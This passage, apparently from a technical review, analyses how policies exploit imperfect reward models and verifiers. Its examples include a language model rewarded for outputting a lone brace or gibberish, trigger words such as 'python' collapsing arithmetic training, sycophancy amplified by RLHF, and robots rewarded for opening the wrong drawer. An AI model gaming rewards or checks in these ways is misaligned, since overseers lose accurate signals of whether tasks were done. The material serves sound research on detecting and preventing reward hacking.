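| Small model, untuned | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | No |

The run with the fine-tuned verifier looked normal for about 450 training steps, and then its reward jumped. Huang and colleagues had been checking samples with GPT-4o, whose judgements agreed closely with those of two people, and the share of answers it judged correct later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as a correct answer. Its benchmark scores eventually collapsed too. The table doesn't show this collapse because the 55.6 comes from the best point of the run.

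The same thing happened on two other datasets. On a second set of mathematics problems, the policy scored 55.5 when trained with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7 when trained with rules alone. On general science questions, it scored 35.9 with the verifier, slightly below the 36.4 it had before any training, and 41.4 with rules alone.

The other runs don't support the conclusion that more accurate verifiers are easier to exploit. General-verifier, which another group had fine-tuned for verification, was more accurate than both versions of the small model, and Huang and colleagues saw no sign of exploitation. They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without written reasoning. It too was more accurate offline than the small model, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Across these verifiers, offline accuracy didn't determine whether exploitation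 occurred.

A likely reason is that the offline test contained nothing like the exploit. Its answers were ordinary attempts by capable language models, presumably never just a single brace, so the test did not measure whether a verifier would accept one. A precision of 98.3%, far higher than any robot detector has achieved on FailBench, did not stop a policy from exploiting the verifier.

### Correlations across many reward models

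A single bad verifier could be a fluke, so it helps to look at more of them. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same base model to score chat responses, flipping a different share of the human preference labels in the training data for each. They treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect judges of it, which gave 90 pairs.

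For each pair, they measured how often the judge agreed with the truth about which of two responses was better. They also measured how much of the possible improvement a policy kept when it trained on the judge instead of the truth:

share of improvement kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average true reward of a policy, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the judge, and π\* is the policy optimized in the same way against the true reward. A value of 1 means that π improved as much as π\*. The formula also applies to the WidowX results if the person's rewards are treated as the true rewards. Training with RoboReward 8B gave 64% of the improvement obtained with the person's rewards on the monkey task and 88% on the drawer task, compared with 7% and 44% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

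Wen and colleagues optimized the policies with best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest, and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to its starting point. The correlation between the judge's accuracy and the share of improvement kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO.

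They call this correlation weak, whereas Lee and colleagues call their 0.83 strong. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation a straight-line fit accounts for, is 69% for the robot simulations, 57% for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. These results differ less than the words "weak" and "strong" imply. Lee and colleagues also included an untuned model, which would tend to raise their figure. Neither correlation rests on much independent evidence, since Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models.

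A correlation of this size is enough to avoid the worst reward models but not to find the best one. Wen and colleagues ranked the policy trained on the most accurate judge among the nine and averaged the reciprocal of its rank. The average would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It was 0.52 under PPO. Judges with similar accuracy also produced policies that kept quite different shares of the improvement.

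Creating the reward models by flipping labels at random probably makes offline accuracy look like a better predictor of policy quality than it is. The flips mostly add random error, which is harder for a policy to exploit than a mistake the detector repeats every time, such as accepting the wrong drawer.

They also looked for test sets that predict the outcome better. Using responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help, and the quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the best test pairs matched a good response with a middling one, probably because a strongly optimized policy has improved enough that those are the distinctions left to make. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. Comparing more responses to each prompt also helped.

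*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives compatible advice. It recommends using test responses from many different models, several comparisons per prompt, and pairs that differ in correctness but otherwise as little as possible. If this carries over to robots, a test for a reward model should include many near-misses, which FailBench mostly leaves out.

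### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

An accurate reward model can train a poor policy even if the policy doesn't exploit it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the current policy does. A less accurate model whose rewards vary more can produce a better policy in the same training time.

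Even a perfect yes-or-no detector can give a policy almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a policy opens the middle drawer once in 100 attempts, so the detector gives 99 zeros and a single 1. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That is about 0.01 here, compared with 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time. A detector that gives partial credit for reaching the handle lets the policy learn from the 99 failures, even if some of the grades are wrong. This may be part of why graded rewards did better in Lee and colleagues' simulations.

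Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the detector, so an accuracy score on recordings the policy didn't produce can't measure it. But high variance is not evidence that a detector is safe. If the detector gives full reward for opening the upper drawer instead of the correct one, its rewards vary more than those of a perfect detector, and the policy quickly learns the wrong task.

### What an offline score can rank

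Offline scores are most useful for ruling detectors out. A detector that can barely separate success from failure on recordings of a robot's own tasks is unlikely to train that robot well, and none of these studies gives a reason to try it. A large gap between two detectors is also a good reason to choose the higher-scoring one, if both give the same kind of reward and the test resembles the task. Robometer scored well above RoboReward offline, and RoboReward well above Gemini, and in both cases the higher-scoring detector also trained the better policy. There is no similar evidence for gaps of a few hundredths on a benchmark, and two benchmarks may even rank the same detectors differently.

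An offline score doesn't show how often the detector will accept failures once a policy has trained on it, and neither does the policy's success rate. For example, two policies could each open the middle drawer in 80% of attempts. In the other 20%, one fumbles the handle and the detector rejects every attempt, while the other opens the upper drawer and the detector accepts every attempt. The success rates above wouldn't distinguish these policies, but a dataset filtered with the detector would contain no failures in the first case and 20% failures in the second.

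Measuring exploitability requires a training run rewarded by the detector, another rewarded by ground truth, and the detector's classifications for both. Lee and colleagues included a run with human rewards but didn't report the classifications, while Liang and colleagues reported them without a ground-truth run.

Huang and colleagues came closest, because they tracked both the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's. On the science questions, the verifier's average reward ended up about 0.2 higher than GPT-4o's. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, that gap equals the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so at least about 20% of answers were wrong but accepted. To measure the gap, they had to collect new answers from the policy at each checkpoint and have a separate judge mark them.

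## Why can a small error rate grow under optimization?

Optimizing a policy against a fixed detector's outputs changes the mix of failures the detector has to classify. Failures that it rejects become rarer and failures that it accepts become more common, so its false-positive rate rises toward its error rate on the kinds of failure it misclassifies most often. The policy can keep improving while this happens.

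### Two rounds of filtering

Suppose a policy told to "open the middle drawer" succeeds in 20% of attempts, opens the upper drawer instead in 2%, and fails more obviously in the other 78%. A detector accepts 95% of the successes, 90% of the wrong-object failures and 1% of the obvious failures. These rates are invented. The detector classifies 19% + 0.2% + 77.2% = 96.4% of attempts correctly. It wrongly accepts 1.8% + 0.78% = 2.58% of attempts, and 80% of attempts are failures, so its false-positive rate is 2.58/80 = 3.2%. Its balanced accuracy is 96%, far above the 77% of the best detector on FailBench.

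A laboratory now keeps only the accepted rollouts and trains the next policy to imitate them. Assume that the refit is exact, so the new policy produces the three outcomes in the same proportions as the accepted rollouts. Assume also that the detector still accepts each outcome at the same rate as before. The detector accepted 21.58% of the attempts, made up of 19 points of successes, 1.8 of wrong-object failures and 0.78 of plain failures. Dividing each by 21.58 gives the new policy, and repeating the calculation gives the one after that:

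| | Initial policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 2% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Plain failure | 78% | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| Detector's accuracy | 96.4% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 63% | 90% |
| Accepted failures per attempt | 2.6% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The false-positive rate rises about twentyfold in one round, mostly because the plain failures, which the detector caught, have nearly disappeared. Accepted failures per attempt rise only threefold.

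The damage comes from the detector accepting one kind of failure more often than the other. A hypothetical detector that accepted 95% of successes and 3.2% of each kind of failure would have the same offline accuracy and false-positive rate, and one round of filtering with it would also produce a policy that succeeds 88% of the time. After two rounds, that policy would succeed 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% using the original detector, and the hypothetical detector's false-positive rate would still be 3.2%.

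After k rounds, the share of each outcome is proportional to

initial share × (acceptance rate)^k.

Each round of filtering therefore multiplies the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. This removes the failures slowly, and after ten rounds they still make up 5.5% of attempts.

If the detector accepts 99% of wrong-object failures instead of 90%, its accuracy on the initial policy's rollouts falls only from 96.4% to 96.2%. But the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes now grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, in every round. It starts at 0.1 and passes 1 after 56 rounds, when wrong-object failures outnumber successes. The success rate peaks at 90.2% after two rounds and then declines, while the share of attempts that the detector accepts keeps rising toward 99%.

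### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning shifts a policy in much the same way as repeated filtering, though few laboratories would filter 56 times. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the initial one. Under this penalty, the optimal policy gives each rollout a probability proportional to its initial probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

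To see why, write π₀(τ) for the probability that the initial policy produces rollout τ, r(τ) for the rollout's reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)).

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new policy and the initial one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra variable that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another brings no gain, so the derivative for every rollout must be zero:

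r(τ) − β (log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives

log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) = r(τ)/β − (λ + β)/β.

The last term is the same for every rollout, so after taking exponentials it becomes a constant factor, written here as 1/Z:

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial policy's rollouts. The objective is strictly concave, meaning it curves downward everywhere, so this maximum is the only one.

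Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the initial policy is the prior and the reward is evidence about which behaviour is best. On this reading, a false positive is misleading evidence, and a small β gives it a lot of weight.

Filtering fits the same formula. If the reward is 1 for an accepted rollout and 0 for a rejected one, an accepted rollout gets exp(1/β) times the weight of a rejected one, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 0.2. As β approaches 0, rejected rollouts lose all their weight, leaving only those a filter would keep. In the drawer example, where the detector accepts 90% of wrong-object failures, β = 1 gives 38% successes and 3.7% wrong-object failures, and β = 0.2 gives 86% and 8.1%. A stronger penalty reduces both outcomes by almost the same factor,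 so it doesn't help the policy tell the drawers apart.

Fan also shows that when a policy network can't represent the optimum exactly, imitating the initial policy's samples, each weighted by exp(r/β), finds the closest policy the network can represent, as measured by one version of KL divergence. Filtering and imitating therefore has the same target as penalized reinforcement learning in the limit of a weak penalty, though practical algorithms may not reach it.

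### Which outcomes become more common

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average for all the policy's rollouts. This follows from the formula. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The average weight of outcome c is then about 1 + r̄(c)/β, where r̄(c) is its mean reward, and the average weight of all rollouts is about 1 + r̄/β. Dividing one by the other gives

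new share ≈ old share × (1 + (r̄(c) − r̄)/β).

In the drawer example, an outcome's mean reward is the rate at which the detector accepts it: 0.95 for successes, 0.90 for wrong-object failures and 0.01 for plain failures. The average over the initial policy is 0.216, so optimization makes both successes and wrong-object failures more common. A type of failure can grow even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores above the average, which is easy when most of a weak policy's attempts score close to zero.

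The detector's average acceptance rate rises as the policy improves. After one round of filtering it is 0.912, just above the 0.90 rate for wrong-object failures, so their share begins to fall in the second round. If the detector accepted 99% of these failures, the average would stay below their rate as long as any other outcome remained, and their share would keep growing.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that agree with a user's false belief, and gives an exact version for any strength of optimization. In the exact version, the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance, over the initial policy's outputs, between the behaviour and exp(r/β), divided by Z. If the behaviour is either present or absent, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its initial frequency, so reweighting alone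 can't produce a behaviour that the initial policy never shows.

To test the direction of the effect, one experiment generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the false belief on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward, and reduced it on the other prompts.

Real training can also produce behaviour that the initial policy lacked, as Luo and colleagues point out, so reweighting is only a first approximation to what a fine-tuned robot policy does. It may be too optimistic because it leaves out any exploit the policy discovers during training.

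Under strong optimization, whether a type of outcome becomes more common depends mainly on its highest scores rather than its mean score. This is because optimization weights each rollout by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimization. For example, if a type of failure makes up 5% of rollouts, nine-tenths of these failures might score 0.1 and the rest 1, while every other rollout scores 0.5. The failures' mean score is 0.19, and at β = 1 their share falls to 3.9%. At β = 0.1, the few that score 1 raise that share to 44%, which a check based on mean scores would miss.

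### When success rises and when it falls

Luo and colleagues use the formula to distinguish two situations. When plain failures are common and score low, successes and high-scoring failures both score above average, so both become more frequent as plain failures become rarer. When a type of failure scores highest, strong optimization eventually lowers the success rate.

The same detector can produce both patterns, one after the other. In the drawer example with 99% acceptance, success and wrong-object failures rise together for two rounds, and then success falls while wrong-object failures keep rising. Luo and colleagues observed both patterns in their robot experiments.

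A laboratory can notice a falling success rate if it measures success independently of the detector. But when true successes and false positives both become more common, the true success rate, the detector's reward and the number of accepted rollouts all rise, so the laboratory can't detect the problem from any of these measures.

### Best-of-n selection and the first measurements

Researchers first measured exploitation systematically in language models, by checking for a fall in true quality. Many of these measurements used best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. This method applies optimization pressure without training, and the KL divergence it produces has an exact formula.

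To derive it, rank the initial policy's outputs by score, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An output at rank u wins if the other n − 1 outputs all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the output's probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n. Therefore

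KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples once n is large.

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. A yes-or-no detector gives every accepted rollout the same score, so a larger n only makes it more likely that at least one is accepted. In the drawer example, picking at random among the accepted rollouts from a very large sample gives 88% successes and 8.3% wrong-object failures, the same as one round of filtering. The divergence can't exceed log(1/0.2158), or 1.5 nats, for any n. A graded score has no such ceiling, because drawing more samples keeps producing higher scores.

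Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They needed to measure the true reward thousands of times, which would have been too expensive with people. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

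Two simple curves fitted the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, they are

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d).

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the loss that later offsets it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its prediction at n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the initial policy. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

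"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" considers whether random noise in the reward model could explain why the gold score, the paper's measure of true reward, eventually falls under optimization. If the noise is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high reward model score partly selects for lucky errors. The gold score should then rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it shouldn't fall. The paper attributes the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which high scores no longer go with high quality.

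"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty mostly acted like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though the paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same optimization pressure under different methods.

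Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent the late decline in reinforcement learning, and that penalty also reduced performance considerably. When they trained five reward models and used the lowest score, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. The lowest score only protects against a failure if at least one of the five models scores it low, so five detectors that all accept the wrong drawer would give the policy the same incentive as one.

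Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It models the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the initial one can then gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect judge. Choosing the best of ten answers moves the policy 1.4 nats from the initial one, so the gain can't exceed 1.68σ. The expected gain with a perfect judge is 1.54σ.

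If the judge has learned from M comparisons, the gain is also at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies. Once K exceeds about log(pM), further optimization can gain little more from what the judge has learned and mostly selects for the judge's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold gain followed the square root of log M, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), although for the smallest reward model a plain log M fitted about equally well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4, which suggests that adding ordinary training data is a slow way to make a detector robust. The experiments selected or reweighted fixed samples and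 did not train a policy, and the data were comparisons between answers, so the exact rate may not apply to success labels for robots.

### How AUROC hides one kind of failure

A good overall AUROC can coexist with almost no ability to recognize the failure that optimization will amplify. Luo and colleagues sort the success–failure pairs behind it by the type of failure, which makes the overall figure a weighted average:

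AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures).

Each AUROC compares successes with the failures in brackets, and λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures.

Robometer scored 512 rollouts from a drawer policy that had never trained on a learned reward. There were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ, the share of failures that involved the wrong object, is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against the wrong-object failures. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850, which looks respectable. The 95% interval for the 0.539 runs from about 0.45 to 0.63, so Robometer may have been no better than chance at telling the requested drawer from the wrong one.

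With these numbers, the overall AUROC could not have been a sensitive measure of how Robometer scores wrong-object failures. It would have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored every one below every success.

The mix of failure types also changes during training. If wrong-object failures grew from 17% to 70% of all failures and Robometer separated each type from successes as well as before, its overall AUROC would fall from 0.850 to 0.65. In the worked example above, one round of filtering raises their share of failures from 2.5% to 70%.

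Luo and colleagues used a different drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. They pooled 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after further training. Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372, worse than chance, against wrong-object failures. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures.

Ranking wrong-object failures below successes isn't enough to make a reward safe. For the policy with the 0.850 figure, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the average, so by the rule for weak optimization both should become more common.

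### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

The drawer example is a special case of a more general result. Lukas Fluri's *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* summarizes a 2025 paper, written with five colleagues, on when a small error in a learned reward guarantees a good policy. The answer is in terms of regret, which measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

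A policy takes actions in a series of states, and a distribution D describes how often each state–action pair appears in the reward model's training data. The model's average error over D is at most ε, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and the policy then maximizes the learned reward perfectly. Fluri calls D safe, for a chosen ε and regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

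If D gives some probability to every state–action pair, then some positive ε makes it safe. The following condition is sufficient:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L.

R is the true reward for one step, J is a policy's total discounted reward, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The smallest probability in D is what makes the bound so strict. Suppose there are a million state–action pairs, all equally common in the data, and the regret limit is 0.1. Even in the most favourable case, where (1 − γ) × (range of J / range of R) equals 1, the error would have to be below about 7 in 100 million. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it much.

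For a fixed ε, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits have a combined probability below ε under D. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those pairs a high reward and is correct everywhere else. The model's average error is small because the data rarely includes those pairs, but the high-regret policy is optimal under the model.

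The drawer policy fits this if we count a whole rollout as a single action. Wrong-object failures make up 2% of the initial rollouts, so a detector that accepts all of them and classifies every other rollout correctly is 98% accurate. A policy that always opens the upper drawer gets full reward from this detector but never succeeds, so its regret is 1. A test on the initial rollouts that tolerates more than 2% error therefore can't rule out the worst possible policy.

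Collecting different data doesn't always help. Suppose the error rate is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share any state–action pairs. Then no data distribution is safe, because none can give enough weight to every policy. At an error rate of 5%, 20 such policies are enough.

Optimization can still produce a bad policy when training penalizes moving away from the initial policy. If ε is small enough and the initial policy isn't already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included, Fluri's result guarantees that training ends with less regret than the initial policy had, but the trained policy can still be poor. For a fixed ε, D is still unsafe if a worst-case policy visits only pairs with a combined probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite number that depends on the penalty and the task. The bad behaviour has to be rarer in the data than it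 would without the penalty, and the reward model has to overrate it by enough to outweigh the penalty.

The same holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, when the reward model is trained on data from the initial policy. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the initial policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri expects this to be common, because the number of possible answers is enormous and a language model gives most of them almost no probability.

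These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with a small average error exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Fluri describes the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

A strong KL penalty also limits how far a policy can exploit a success detector, because the detector's reward is bounded. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and the normalizer Z is at least 1, so the KL-regularized optimum can multiply the frequency of any failure by at most exp(1/β). At β = 1, a failure that starts at one in 1,000 attempts can't exceed about 0.27%. At β = 0.1, the possible increase is about 22,000-fold, so the bound no longer limits that failure.

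## Which detector errors does a policy learn to exploit?

A policy can learn to exploit a detector's false positives only if some behaviour makes them more likely. In the filtering example, false positives did lasting harm when they were concentrated on wrong-object failures, but very little harm when the same false-positive rate was spread evenly over all failures.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines the two kinds of error for verifiers of language-model answers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a word or a format. Both kinds can be false positives or false negatives. Random error rates stay fixed during training, but systematic ones can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the error. Most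 of the evidence comes from language models, because researchers can plant a known error in a verifier and still check every answer against the truth.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

If a verifier's errors are random, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one on average as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often. The difference in average reward is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

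known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Under random errors, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

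−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and at J = 0 there is no systematic change. A smaller positive J slows learning but leads to the same end.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping correct verdicts at random. It solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result is the average of five runs:

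| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The outcome changes around J = 0, as the theory predicts. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same J. Going by the formula, this may be because a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives many rewards at random, which raises σ. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 0.68 with these false positives and 1.56 with the equivalent false negatives, so the false positives slow early learning more. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formulas for the end of training, but those predict faster convergence for a verifier with no false negatives, which is the opposite of the observed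 result.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that noise changes only the speed of learning. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the noisy runs would have ended. Their theory predicts that, with a KL penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so noise would also lower the final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with planted noise. Using more computation to sample more answers per problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by the noise.

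Some models nevertheless tolerate a lot of random noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The model learned nothing when half the rewards were inverted. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. J alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, even for random errors.

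Random noise can also be corrected if its rates are known. The average reward from a noisy verifier is the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward, so subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J gives the true reward on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. The backward correction amplifies the remaining noise when J is small. It also can't remove a systematic false positive, because it applies the same two constants to every verdict, so an accepted rollout that opened the wrong drawer gets the same corrected reward as an accepted success. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy could exploit.

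For a detector with systematic errors, J can still be calculated, but it changes as the policy learns. The drawer detector from the previous section, which accepts 99% of wrong-object failures, has a J of 0.92 on the initial policy's rollouts. J drops to 0.24 after one round of filtering and to −0.04 after two, and from then on the success rate falls. In each round, the sign of J correctly indicates whether the success rate will rise or fall, but the value measured before training doesn't show that the sign will change.

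### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, both of which started at about 20% correct. Each training step used four answers to each of 64 new problems, and a run lasted 500 steps. The verifier knew the right answer but made one planted error throughout the run. The researchers then tested each trained model on 500 new problems:

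| Planted error | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
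| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They say that random noise and systematic false negatives delay learning but leave the model at a similar final level. This fits the Qwen results well. Randomly rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo's result by 13.5 percentage points, which is hard to call similar, although longer training might have closed some of the gap.

Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected right answers containing the formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then improved as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected everything written in English, so its false-negative rate started close to 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers, and both then learned the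 arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every correct answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

Systematic false positives had much worse effects. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so advantages within a group were close to zero and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The models still did better than before training, since producing an approximately correct answer is a step toward producing the correct one.

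The size of the accepted region didn't predict how much the verifier harmed training. Another experiment cut the region of accepted answers in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This one-sided verifier had a lower initial false-positive rate than the two-sided one, but it trained worse models, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided reward pushes a model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

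### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

The "Certainly" and "python" verifiers apply the same rule with a different word. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Models trained with "python" wrote Python code for the sum, which they could not run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

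Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated as if ground truth had set the rewards. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average. For example, if two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A word that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

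They calculated this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training, then trained a separate model with each of about 60 phrases as the trigger. Their four worked examples show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
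| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. They spread along with correct answers, and once every answer contained them, the verifier accepted every answer. When the conditional advantage was negative, the result depended on how common the trigger was. "Let me verify" was rare enough that rewarding correct answers, which seldom contained it, eliminated it. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering. Each setting was run only once, and a time limit cut short some of the roughly 60 runs, so the boundary between rare and common is approximate.

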